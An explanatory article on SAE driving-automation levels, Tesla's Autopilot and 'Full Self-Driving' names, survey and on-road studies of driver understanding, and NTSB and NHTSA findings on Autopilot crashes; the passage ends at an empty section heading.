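# Tesla Autopilot, SAE Level 2 and the dispute over misleading names

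## What does Level 2 require of the driver, and how has it been sold?

Driving automation is the use of hardware and software to do part or all of the driving of a road vehicle for a sustained period. Engineers, regulators and journalists usually describe such products by a level from 0 to 5, as defined in J3016, a standard first issued in 2014 by SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers. Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise are both Level 2. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver and must continuously watch the road and the system, ready to steer or brake without a prompt. Tesla sold Level 2 systems as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", and the dispute is over whether those names keep drivers from understanding that they have to supervise.

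### The driving task and who performs it

The levels divide up the dynamic driving task, which SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) breaks into six subtasks: steering, speeding up and slowing down, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. Choosing the destination and route is not part of the task. The main parts that distinguish the levels are steering, speed control, and detecting and responding to objects and events.

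A Level 1 feature steers or controls speed, but not both at once. The usual example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car in front. A Level 2 feature does both on a sustained basis within its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its maker designed it for). The driver supervises the system and completes the task of detecting and responding to objects and events. At Level 3, the system performs the entire driving task within its domain. The person in the driver's seat need not supervise it, but must take over when the system signals them to.

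| Level | What the feature does while it is on | What the person in the driver's seat does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained; at most, warnings and momentary emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives, does everything else and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Drives, detects and responds to events, supervises |
| 3 | Performs the whole driving task within its domain | Takes over on request, or when the vehicle evidently fails |
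| 4 | Performs the whole task within its domain and copes with its own failures | Rides as a passenger |
| 5 | Does the same wherever a typically skilled human could drive | Rides as a passenger |

A Level 2 feature has only a limited ability to detect and respond to events, and there are some it cannot recognise at all, so the driver must be ready to brake or steer without warning. If a lorry is standing still in the lane ahead of a car travelling at 110 km/h on a motorway, the system may well detect it and brake, and perhaps on most days it does. The driver must still notice the lorry, judge whether the car is slowing enough, and brake or steer if it is not. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, made this point about Super Cruise in an interview with Brooke and Visnic, editors at SAE's magazines. She said the driver has to be ready to take over with or without notice, for instance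 when something falls off the truck ahead.

At Level 3, the system has to detect and avoid the same lorry, and the person in the driver's seat may be looking elsewhere. SAE International counts responses to safety-critical and time-critical events as part of an automated system's normal operation. Wendling told Brooke and Visnic that handing the task to a human in the middle of such an event "doesn't make sense", and added that German law already reflects this.

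At Level 3, a person must still take over if, for example, the system cannot find a way past a crashed lorry. The system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the person takes over and steers around the wreck. The person must also react to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst tyre, even without a request. SAE International calls this state "receptive" and uses a fire alarm to explain how it differs from monitoring, since people can notice an alarm go off without having watched it. A Level 3 user may therefore stop watching the road but may not fall asleep. A Level 2 driver must keep watching the road, apart from the short glances at a road sign or the radio that all driving involves.

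If the car hits the lorry, the driver has failed in the assigned role at Level 2, while the automated system has failed in its role at Level 3. These roles are technical, and a court may divide the blame differently.

The definitions above come from the April 2021 edition. The standards reseller Nimonik lists a newer one, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), dated 20 September 2026, as the current revision. Its new plain-language descriptors change Level 2 from "Partial Driving Automation" to "Driver support for steering AND speed, with continual driver supervision necessary", plus intervention when needed. They describe Level 3 as automated driving under defined conditions, with a human needed after an alert or an evident malfunction. SAE International cautions that the descriptors are not the definitions themselves. They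 keep the same boundary between Levels 2 and 3, but add the driver's duty to the label, which the old wording omitted. ISO, the international standards body, has also marked its technically equivalent text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), for revision.

### Levels as assigned roles

Under the 2021 edition of SAE International's standard, a level describes the role that the maker designed for the human while a particular feature is on. It applies to the feature rather than the car, and a higher level does not mean a better car. The maker assigns the level, and no set of outside tests could conclusively establish it, because the roles depend on both the design and the instructions to the user. Neither a clumsy system nor a negligent human changes those roles, so someone who stops watching the road at Level 2 is still the driver, though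 a negligent one.

A car that drives from door to door through city traffic, stopping at lights and turning across oncoming lanes without help, is therefore still at Level 2 if its driver must supervise. A feature that only handles slow motorway queues can be Level 3 if the driver is allowed to look away, even though it might be much less capable.

SAE International classifies a prototype by the design of the finished product, so a prototype driverless taxi is Level 4 even with a test driver on board. Instructions to the driver also help determine a feature's level. A company would therefore seem to have a weak case for calling a feature Level 4 if it already sells it to customers with instructions to supervise it, even if it expects the software to be driverless one day.

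SAE International also advises against the term "self-driving". According to the 2021 text, people use it for vehicles with no driver present, for vehicles in which no user is performing the driving task, and for vehicles in which a system performs any part of that task. Under the last usage, a car with adaptive cruise control would be self-driving. SAE lists "autonomous" as another term to avoid, partly because even the most advanced systems follow their users' commands and do not govern themselves.

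SAE International's one-page chart for the general public, which SAE Update reproduced in *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), is worded much more bluntly than the standard. According to the chart, "You are driving" when Level 2 features are on, even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering, and "You must constantly supervise these support features".

### Tesla's names

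Tesla announced Autopilot in October 2014, when it began selling cars with the necessary sensors, and switched on automatic steering through a software update a year later. In October 2016 it began selling another option, called "Full Self-Driving", and promised to deliver most of its functions in later updates. In October 2020 Tesla released the FSD beta, a test version that could drive on city streets, to a small group of customers and then to many more. In spring 2024 it dropped "beta" and renamed the package "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In January 2026, after California's regulator had challenged the name Autopilot, Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States and left cruise control as standard equipment.

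Through all of these changes, every system that Tesla sold to private owners under these names needed a driver to supervise it. Tesla added the word "Supervised" to the product's name about seven and a half years after it introduced the name "Full Self-Driving".

Tesla also runs driverless taxis, a service it launched in Austin in 2025 with an employee on board, using software called Full Self-Driving. A taxi that needs nobody to supervise it or take over is Level 4, while the owner of a private Tesla with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) has a Level 2 feature and a driver's duties. Only the word "Supervised" in the name marks the difference between these roles. The safety researcher Philip Koopman argues in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that manufacturers can have a strong incentive to blur this difference, and that doing so becomes dangerous once drivers overestimate the automation and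 no longer see why they must keep paying attention.

### "Level 2+"

Other companies have used a number instead of a name. The chipmaker Nvidia used "Level 2+" in January 2019 to launch a computer and software package for carmakers. By 2021, Brooke and Visnic told Wendling, several suppliers were using the term for technology that they believed bridged Levels 2 and 3. Wendling replied that there is "no such thing as Level 2-Plus" and said, "There are no in-betweens!" The 2021 standard does not mention "2+", but it rejects qualified and fractional levels, giving 2.5 and 4.7 as examples, because they would make the division of roles between human and system less clear.

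The systems the label is meant for are now reaching ordinary buyers. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Mercedes-Benz is bringing MB.Drive Assist Pro to the United States, beginning with an early-access programme in some California cities in December 2026. The system assists the driver from the start of a trip to its end. A month earlier, Walford reported in the same column that the carmaker Stellantis and the British software company Wayve had shown supervised, hands-free, door-to-door driving on prototypes of a small Fiat and a Maserati. Both systems are driver support under J3016, regardless of how they are marketed.

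There is a reasonable case for the label "Level 2+", because Level 2 covers both a system that keeps to its lane on a dry motorway and one that crosses a city, and buyers would like to know which is on offer. SAE International instead states the level together with the operational design domain, as in "Level 2, on motorways" or "Level 2, on most roads". This gives buyers the information without hinting that the driver has less to do. "2+" suggests a position part of the way to Level 3, but the levels record only the driver's role, which is the same in a "2+" car as in any other Level 2 car.

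In *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (2026), Kim, Novakazi and colleagues point out that vehicle regulations are moving towards permitting Level 2 systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel and that start lane changes on their own. They suggest that drivers may find such systems even harder to tell from Level 3.

### How supervision fails

A Level 2 car depends on its driver's attention, so makers build in driver monitoring, the sensors and warnings that check for it. Wendling told Brooke and Visnic that the most common type in 2021 detected touch and turning force on the steering wheel. Users could easily defeat Tesla's version by hanging a weight on the wheel, and some left the driver's seat. In May 2021 Tesla announced that it would also use the camera inside the cabin. Super Cruise, a hands-free system, had relied on a camera from the start. It follows the driver's face and switches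 the feature off if attention lapses. ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025) gathers the requirements for such monitoring at Level 2 but sets no technical thresholds.

Monitoring a driver's hands and eyes measures attention only indirectly. It can detect that a driver has stopped paying attention, but not why. There are at least three possible reasons, and the case of the stopped lorry helps to distinguish them.

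Misunderstanding is a false belief about what the system can do or what the driver must do. A driver who thinks the car will brake for any obstacle, or that the law allows reading at the wheel, sees no reason to watch the road. Product names and advertising could plausibly cause such beliefs, and better information could plausibly correct them.

Complacency is a lapse in attention by a driver who may know the rules well. After months in which the car has braked for every queue, such a driver looks at a phone for a few seconds too long. A new name would do little to prevent this, because the driver already understands the system. Driver monitoring is aimed at this problem more than at the others, and SAE International, in its note on the subject, includes over-reliance due to complacency among the things monitoring is meant to counter.

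Mode confusion occurs when the driver does not know whether the system is on, or which part of it is. A tug at the wheel may have cancelled the steering but not the cruise control, so the driver expects the car to steer when it no longer does. The design of modern cars makes this more likely. According to SAE International, a single vehicle may offer cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated parking at Level 4, and the driver's duties change with each. Kim and colleagues report that MEDIATOR, a European research project, tried to reduce mode confusion by combining Levels 1 and 2 as "assisted driving". A clearer display is probably the more direct remedy.

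In practice, these causes overlap. A driver who overrates the system will probably grow complacent sooner, and a long run of uneventful trips can convince a driver that the car handles everything. A crash record may show that the driver's hands were off the wheel for the last ten seconds, which is consistent with any of the three causes. A survey can detect false beliefs, but it cannot measure how often those beliefs, rather than boredom or a misread display, kept a driver's eyes off the road.

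## Do level labels and product names mislead drivers?

Drivers may misunderstand a Level 2 system because of its level label or its product name. Critics often make the two complaints together, but researchers have tested the effect of product names more directly. The case against the levels rests mostly on argument, plus one modest set of surveys. In one large survey on product names, people told only a system's name judged more things safe to do with "Autopilot" than with any of its rivals.

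### What the levels leave out

In *Unsafe At Any Level*, Canellas and Haga (2020) attack the whole SAE framework, starting with its labels. Both came to cars from research on how people work with automation in aviation and the military. The J3016 names run from "No Driving Automation" through "Partial" and "Conditional" to "Full Driving Automation", and only "Driver Assistance" at Level 1 mentions a person. Canellas and Haga describe the framework as "leftover allocation", in which engineers automate as much as the technology permits and assume that somebody will do the rest.

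At Level 2 the driver's remaining job is mainly to watch. According to Canellas and Haga, engineers have known since the 1950s that people cannot monitor a system for long. A driver who only monitors loses track of the situation, so a failure comes as a surprise and the workload jumps from almost nothing to far too much. The driver's skills also fade without practice. The driver must also judge when to switch the system on or off, although that depends on workings the driver cannot see. Canellas and Haga compare the arrangement to a two-person assignment in which only your teammate gets the instructions, but you have to finish the job without warning if the teammate fails and take all the blame if it goes wrong.

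Most of this is an argument against Level 2 driving itself, whatever it is called, and concerns complacency more than misunderstanding. The narrower objection to the label, that "Partial Driving Automation" gives a buyer no information about supervision, seems right. SAE International comes close to conceding it in its 2026 descriptors, which include continual supervision in the Level 2 label.

Defenders of the levels can reply that J3016 is an engineering vocabulary. SAE International's *J3016* (2018), the edition that Canellas and Haga criticise, offers "a taxonomy with detailed definitions", and they quote its caveat that the levels are "not a specification". The Level 2 definition they reproduce has more words about the driver than about the system. In a 2017 presentation, SAE International listed clarifying the driver's role among the reasons for having levels, and its public chart spells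 out the driver's duty. The levels therefore state what the human must do but leave open whether a human can do it, which is a question for safety research and regulation.

The reply is weaker because carmakers and journalists also use "Level 2" with buyers who will never read J3016, and a 2 on a scale that ends at 5 can easily look like a score. Canellas and Haga's criticism also has support from Thomas Sheridan, who devised levels of automation in 1978. Sheridan has since said that his levels were never meant to prescribe designs, and has criticised the vehicle levels as a means of communication too.

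### Koopman's proposals

Koopman would revise the levels for regulators and stop using them with the public. In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), he accepts that J3016 rules out "2+" but argues that people use the term anyway and mean different things by it. He defines it as a Level 2 feature that can also change roads, by turning at an intersection or taking an exit ramp at an interchange. A feature that can change lanes but only follows one road is still Level 2.

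Koopman wants legislators to put Level 2+ in the same category as Level 3. He argues that drivers become less attentive as the car drives better, so the car has to keep itself safe for the 10 or 30 seconds, or longer, that a driver may need to re-engage. The plus sign would then mark a system that needs more safeguards, though buyers might well go on reading it as the upgrade that marketing implies. The proposal makes more sense in a statute, where a simple test matters more than what a symbol suggests. It is also something of a retreat from his position in November 2022, when he called "Level 2+" a "totally made up marketing term" and proposed treating any car that turns at intersections without driver input as a prototype autonomous vehicle, not as Level 2.

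In April 2021, Koopman proposed a classification for public discussion that sorts vehicles by the human's role. It had four modes, and the current version adds a fifth for road testing.

| Koopman's mode | Who drives | What the human does | Nearest J3016 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Human | Drives, with help | 1 and part of 2 |
| Supervised | Vehicle | Watches the road and answers for driving safety | 2 and 3 |
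| Automated | Vehicle | May look away, but sees to seat belts, cargo and the aftermath of a crash | 4 and 5 |
| Autonomous | Vehicle | Nothing | 4 and 5, plus safety duties beyond J3016 |
| Road testing | Vehicle | Supervises as a trained safety driver | No separate level |

Unlike "Partial Driving Automation," the name "Supervised" indicates that the driver must supervise the car. Koopman would also hold the driver responsible for safety unless the car does something dangerous that a reasonable driver could not have caught.

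Koopman's treatment of Level 3 is more doubtful. He files it under "Supervised" because he reads J3016 as requiring the Level 3 user to monitor the vehicle and be ready to take over without notice. SAE International says that user need not watch the road. If SAE is right about its own standard, Koopman's term would wrongly imply that Level 3 users must supervise. That mistake is safer than the opposite one, but it blurs the boundary drivers most need to know, between systems they must supervise and systems they need not.

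Koopman offers the modes as a complement to the engineering levels. No set of general terms could teach drivers everything they need to know, because they also have to learn how to behave with the particular system in their car. *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems* makes this point about a similar scheme from BASt, Germany's highway research institute.

### A test of plainer terms

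In July 2018, researchers at the MIT AgeLab and Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, used online surveys to test whether plainer terms for vehicle automation would help. *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, by Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, reports that 181 people saw a new set of terms and definitions, while 111 saw SAE International's. Their average age was about 62. For each kind of automation, respondents read the term and its definition, then ticked which of four tasks they would still perform: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the environment, and responding in an emergency. The maximum score for each answer was four.

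Seppelt and colleagues tried three versions of the new terms and used the best scorer for each kind of automation, but the new terms still did significantly better in only two of six comparisons and significantly worse in two. For example, "Assisted Driving" scored higher than "Driver Assistance", but "Conditional Self-Driving" scored lower than "High Driving Automation". At Level 2, "Supervised Driving" scored about 2.6 out of 4, which was not significantly different from "Partial Driving Automation".

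The surveys don't show that the word "supervised" has no effect, because the terms and definitions changed together. Under the new Level 2 definition, the technology performs all the driving tasks, including monitoring, under human supervision, which may have misled people about their own share of the work. Respondents were also older than drivers in general and were recruited through notices and university websites. They saw names rather than level numbers, so the surveys don't show whether "Level 2" or "Level 2+" alone misleads anyone.

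Respondents did best at the two ends of the scale, which led Seppelt and colleagues to suggest just two terms for consumers, "driving" and "riding". A Level 2 user would be driving. Level 3 fits less well, because the person rides until the car signals them to take over. The surveys did not test these two terms.

### Names without explanations

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, ran the cleanest test of product names. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 drivers in 2018. It covered five Level 2 systems: Tesla's Autopilot, Audi and Acura's Traffic Jam Assist, Cadillac's Super Cruise, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Each driver answered questions about two of the names, chosen at random. Interviewers did not mention brands or explain the systems.

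IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of those who heard the name "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with no more than 33% for any other name. The car news site InsideEVs gives 33% for ProPILOT Assist and 27% for Super Cruise. Six per cent thought a nap would be fine with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems. Teoh found that "Autopilot" had the highest percentage for every behaviour in the survey, and that there was much less variation among the other four names.

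The survey assigned names to people at random and gave them no other information, so the gap must come from the names and whatever they brought to mind. By 2018 that could include years of news about Tesla, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the word "Autopilot" from that of its reputation. This hardly matters for judging Tesla's use of the name, because its customers know the reputation too.

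The answers are a less certain guide to how people drive, because few respondents had driven a car with such a system, and buyers learn more than a system's name before using it. General Motors designed Super Cruise for hands-off driving, so respondents who thought that was safe were not always wrong. The belief that a driver may text, read or sleep is clearly wrong for all five systems. The survey did not include the name "Full Self-Driving".

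Selke's *How NOT to name and describe your Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* describes an earlier study that supports the same conclusion. Nees (2018) asked people to rate 13 terms by whether the human or the system was responsible for steering, speed and monitoring. Words such as "cruise", "pilot" and "assist" were associated with consistent differences in the ratings.

### One system, two descriptions

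The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity supported by American motoring clubs, funded an on-road experiment. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, recruited 90 drivers around Washington, DC, none of whom had driven a Level 2 car. All used the same Cadillac with Super Cruise, its badges covered. Half learned about the system as "AutonoDrive", from material that stressed what it could do, and half as "DriveAssist", from material that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The material was a booklet, a video or a demonstration. Both versions contained the same safety information, and neither said anything false.

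After the training, 88 of the 90 participants knew that they had to pay attention to the road and be ready to steer or brake at all times. But the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident in the car's abilities in seven of 18 scenarios about speed and lane control, and in all eight about avoiding a collision. It was also more willing to eat or talk on the phone while using the system. Drivers can evidently know that they must supervise the car and still believe it will handle a nearby car that swerves, which gives them less reason to supervise it.

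Participants then drove about 31 miles of motorway, but this did not correct their mistaken beliefs. Afterwards, 84% of the DriveAssist group knew that the system could not detect vehicles to its sides, compared with 44% of the AutonoDrive group. The groups' expectations about collisions differed in eight scenarios before the drive and three after it, but the difference shrank only because the DriveAssist group became more confident. Singer and Jenness suggest that an uneventful drive gave people a good impression without testing their beliefs. They contrast this with a simulator study in which Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave drivers incomplete or false descriptions of adaptive cruise control, and the drivers' beliefs became more accurate with experience.

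The AutonoDrive group also kept their hands off the wheel for more of the sampled time (88%, compared with 77% for the DriveAssist group). Super Cruise permits hands-free driving, so this is a sign of confidence more than of misuse. It is more worrying that 23% of the AutonoDrive group took more than five seconds to grasp the wheel when the system handed back control without warning, compared with 6% of the DriveAssist group. In a fact sheet on the study, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020) reports that difference without a caveat. But the full report shows that the effect of the description was not statistically significant at four seconds (p = 0.22), the cut-off the researchers had chosen. A researcher in the passenger seat also told slow drivers to take over, which makes the longer times hard to interpret.

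Singer and Jenness acknowledge that they cannot isolate the name's influence, because the wording, pictures and tone changed along with it. The AutonoDrive booklet showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head, the video's narrator hurried through the limitations in a flat voice, and the demonstrator threw his hands up from the wheel and vouched for the system. In the AutonoDrive group, 42% thought the name oversold the system, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. Singer and Jenness take this as a hint that branding influences even people who recognize that it exaggerates. That may be true, but the people who thought the name oversold the system may not be the same people who overestimated the car's abilities.

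### What regular users expect

People who drive with a system every week can judge it from experience as well as from its name. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024), an IIHS study, surveyed 200 users of Super Cruise, 202 of ProPILOT Assist and 202 of Autopilot. One question asked whether users were comfortable treating the system as self-driving, which Mueller and colleagues' 2022 report explains as letting it drive without having to watch the road. The table shows their answers beside those from the telephone survey. The two surveys asked different questions, so only the order within each column is comparable.

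| System | Heard only the name: hands off the wheel is safe | Regular users: comfortable treating it as self-driving |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 48% | 42% |
| ProPILOT Assist | 33% | 12% |
| Super Cruise | 27% | 53% |

ProPILOT Assist has a modest name, and people had modest expectations of it. Super Cruise doesn't fit this pattern, because expectations of it were the lowest of the three systems among people who knew only the name and the highest among people who used the system.

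The design of the systems probably explains much of this. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long stretches, while ProPILOT Assist requires them to hold it and lets them nudge the steering without switching the system off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey covering four systems. Users whose cars allowed such shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. Advertising may also have contributed. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) points to Super Cruise commercials in which drivers clap along to a song.

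The owners differed too. Most Super Cruise users were over 50, a quarter of Autopilot users were under 35, and men were the majority in both groups but not among ProPILOT Assist users. The owners chose their own cars, and someone who wants to stop watching the road may choose one with that in mind. Mueller and colleagues warn that the results may not generalise for this reason. "Comfortable" is also ambiguous, since it covers both users who think the car needs no supervision and users who know it does but have stopped worrying.

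Interviews can separate complacency from misunderstanding. For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla drivers, most of whom had both systems, between February and June 2022. One driver, who had grown complacent, took his or her eyes off the road for minutes at a time on Autopilot and added, "I know you shouldn't do that". Another misunderstood the system and used Autopilot on city streets without realising that it was meant for highways. Some drivers admitted to putting a weight on the steering wheel, which is clearly a knowing violation.

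Drivers supervised Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta more closely than Autopilot, despite its grander name. Nordhoff and colleagues recorded complacency in 46 accounts of Autopilot and in none of FSD Beta, which 25 drivers described as more work. FSD Beta made too many mistakes for drivers to relax. One driver counted 43 disengagements in an 11-mile round trip, and Tesla had warned users by email that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". A second paper on the same interviews, *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023), found that drivers switched the system off when they expected it to fail, and anticipating failure takes active supervision.

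This is good evidence that experience can outweigh a name, but it concerns a rough early version of the software. Tesla had picked the FSD Beta users partly for their safety scores, 91% of those interviewed were men, and all of them came from online forums and owners' groups. The study also does not fully separate the two products. One driver spoke of nodding off "using FSD" on empty highways, and the researchers counted it under Autopilot. If Koopman is right that attention falls as automation improves, the vigilance of 2022 would not have lasted as the software improved.

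Two interview studies from 2026 cover more experienced users. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* examines the folk theories, or informal explanations of what a system does, of 16 drivers, 12 of them in Teslas. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* covers 17 users of FSD since Tesla began calling it "Supervised", several of whom use it at least 90% of the time. Studies of this size can reveal beliefs that a questionnaire would miss, but they cannot show how common those beliefs are. Without a comparison group using a product with a different name, they also cannot show whether Tesla's name caused the beliefs. Both studies required at least six months' experience, so neither includes people who have just encountered the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

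## Did misunderstanding contribute to crashes?

Most of the evidence on whether false beliefs about Level 2 systems contribute to crashes comes from two US federal agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and makes recommendations, which it cannot enforce. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, investigates defects and can require recalls. Both have found that drivers relied on Autopilot too much. It is harder to establish what those drivers believed about it, partly because some of them died.

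### Williston, Florida

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was travelling on Autopilot at 74 mph (119 km/h) near Williston when a lorry turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. The car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. It displayed seven requests to hold the wheel and followed six of them with a chime. The driver last touched the controls almost two minutes before the crash, to raise the cruising speed. He could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the lorry, but he neither braked nor steered. Autopilot did not brake either, because Tesla had not designed it to recognise crossing traffic.

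The board gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It also said Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla warned against.

The NTSB was less sure what the driver had understood. Tesla's manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and to use automatic steering only on "highways and limited-access roads". The driver had done neither consistently, so the board reasoned that he "either did not know of or did not heed" the manual. The evidence fits both a misunderstanding and a knowing violation, but the board still concluded that his pattern of use indicated he did not understand the system's limits. Its next finding was that investigators could not determine why he was inattentive.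 That is hard to reconcile with the probable cause, which attributes his inattention to overreliance.

Board member Christopher Hart wrote a separate statement about the name, which the chairman, Robert Sumwalt, joined. Hart argued that airline pilots know they still have a crucial job when the autopilot is on, but ordinary drivers may think the word means they don't need to pay attention. Hart also noted that the road near Williston is arguably a highway. A driver who had read the manual could therefore have thought Autopilot was meant for that road.

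None of the board's recommendations dealt with the name. The board asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for, and to find a better way of sensing attention than measuring force on the steering wheel. Tesla had already changed its software in September 2016, so that warnings came sooner and a driver who needed three warnings lost automatic steering for up to an hour. Drivers could still switch Autopilot on wherever the lane markings were good enough. *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (Krisher, 2021) reports that the board's new head, Jennifer Homendy, complained in a letter to Elon Musk that Tesla had not responded to the recommendations in four years. The other five carmakers had replied, according to Courthouse News.

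### Mountain View, California

Walter Huang, a software engineer at Apple, was driving to work on 23 March 2018 when Autopilot steered his Tesla Model X out of its lane at a left-hand exit from US Highway 101 and into the paved wedge between the exit ramp and the main road. The car hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph (114 km/h), and he died in hospital. Phone records showed that he had been active in a video game, and his hands were off the wheel for the last six seconds before the crash, according to ABC7 News' *Driver in 2018 fatal Mountain View Tesla crash was playing video game* (2020).

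According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the probable cause was that Autopilot steered into the wedge because of its limitations, and Huang did not react because he was distracted, probably by the game, and relied too much on Autopilot. The board found that Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring contributed by making it easier for him to become complacent. The cushion in front of the barrier might well have saved him, but an earlier crash had flattened it and the state had not repaired it.

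Huang appears to have known about the fault that killed him. KQED reports that he had told his wife that Autopilot veered towards the same barrier on his way to work. He had also described the problem to his brother and discussed with a friend how a software patch made the car veer. Investigators found that on earlier trips he had to take the wheel there to stay in his lane, ABC7 News reports. Some of this comes from the lawyer for Huang's family, which was suing Tesla, though it partly works against the family because it shows that he had reason to be careful. Sumwalt said at the board's hearing that a driver with that knowledge might at least have been more vigilant at that spot.

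This suggests complacency. Huang must have known that he sometimes had to intervene at that exit, and he would have learned nothing new about the problem from a more modest name. He may still have misjudged how often the fault recurred, or assumed that the car would brake for a barrier even if it steered towards one. The family's lawyer argued that Huang's use of Autopilot was foreseeable, given Tesla's claims about it.

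The evidence of ignorance is better for a driver who survived hitting a parked fire engine in Culver City, California, two months before Huang's crash. Fortune (2019) reports that he bought his Tesla second-hand, partly for Autopilot, and learned to use it from a salesman at a Tesla dealership. He had the manual, which warned drivers never to depend on the system to slow the car, but he had not read it. In the last 13 minutes and 48 seconds of his trip, the car detected his hands on the wheel for 51 seconds. Even so, a driver who hasn't read the manual's warnings may still know that he is supposed to watch the road.

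After the Mountain View crash, the board asked NHTSA to examine Autopilot for defects and to develop standards for driver monitoring. Beene and Levin (2020) also report a call at the hearing to stop letting people in partly automated cars "pretend that they have driverless cars". NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, a later summary of the board's work, stresses complacency, weak monitoring and missing standards, and does not include product names in its list of recurring problems.

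### How NHTSA changed its view

NHTSA opened its first inquiry into Autopilot seven weeks after the Williston crash and closed it in January 2017. In its closing report, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), it said it had found no defect, but that this was not a finding that none existed. It estimated that the Williston driver could have seen the lorry for at least seven seconds, and called distraction of that length "uncommon, but foreseeable". Most of the other crashes it reviewed developed in less than three or four seconds. It accepted that Tesla had considered inattentive drivers when designing Autopilot and had dealt with the risk. In a footnote, it acknowledged that other jurisdictions had concerns about the name, but said that question was outside the inquiry's scope.

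The agency held to this position after Mountain View. In a letter to the board, NHTSA (2020) wrote that it had not determined that a defect investigation of Autopilot was warranted "at this time". It stressed that Level 2 systems assist drivers and do not relieve them of any responsibility. This correctly describes the driver's role under J3016 but does not address the board's concern that drivers predictably fail to perform it.

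A series of collisions with parked emergency vehicles led the agency to change course. In August 2021 it opened a new investigation, citing 12 crashes in which Teslas had hit police and fire vehicles. In June 2022 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, which it closed in April 2024 after reviewing 956 reported crashes. The table shows how NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts those crashes.

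| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently switched off the steering by accident while cruise control stayed on | 111 | 0 |
| Set aside: another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Set aside: evidence inconclusive | 131 | 4 |
| Set aside: Autopilot not fully on, or crash unrelated to it | 81 | 7 |
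| Set aside: FSD Beta in use | 75 | 1 |
| Set aside: other | 37 | 0 |

The 13 fatal frontal crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was at least ten. A car at 70 mph covers about 156 metres in five seconds. Investigators could also examine drivers' reactions in 135 incidents. In 82% of these, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and in 78% the driver did not steer or steered less than a second before impact. These drivers had satisfied the attention checks Tesla used before the recall.

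NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier". Autopilot did a lot of the driving and was easy to switch on, but had weak checks on the driver. When a driver tried to steer, it resisted and then switched its own steering off. Rival systems in the tests paused their steering and resumed it afterwards, which made it easier for drivers to stay involved.

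This time the agency also criticised the name, writing that "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control and may lead people to trust the system too much, while rivals generally use words such as "assist" or "team". The surveys of drivers' beliefs support this concern, but in discussing the name NHTSA did not connect it to any particular crash.

In December 2023, after NHTSA discussed its findings with Tesla, the company filed recall 23V838, which covered about two million cars. Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update meant to make warnings more effective and reduce mode confusion, but it did not change Autopilot's name.

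### What late braking shows

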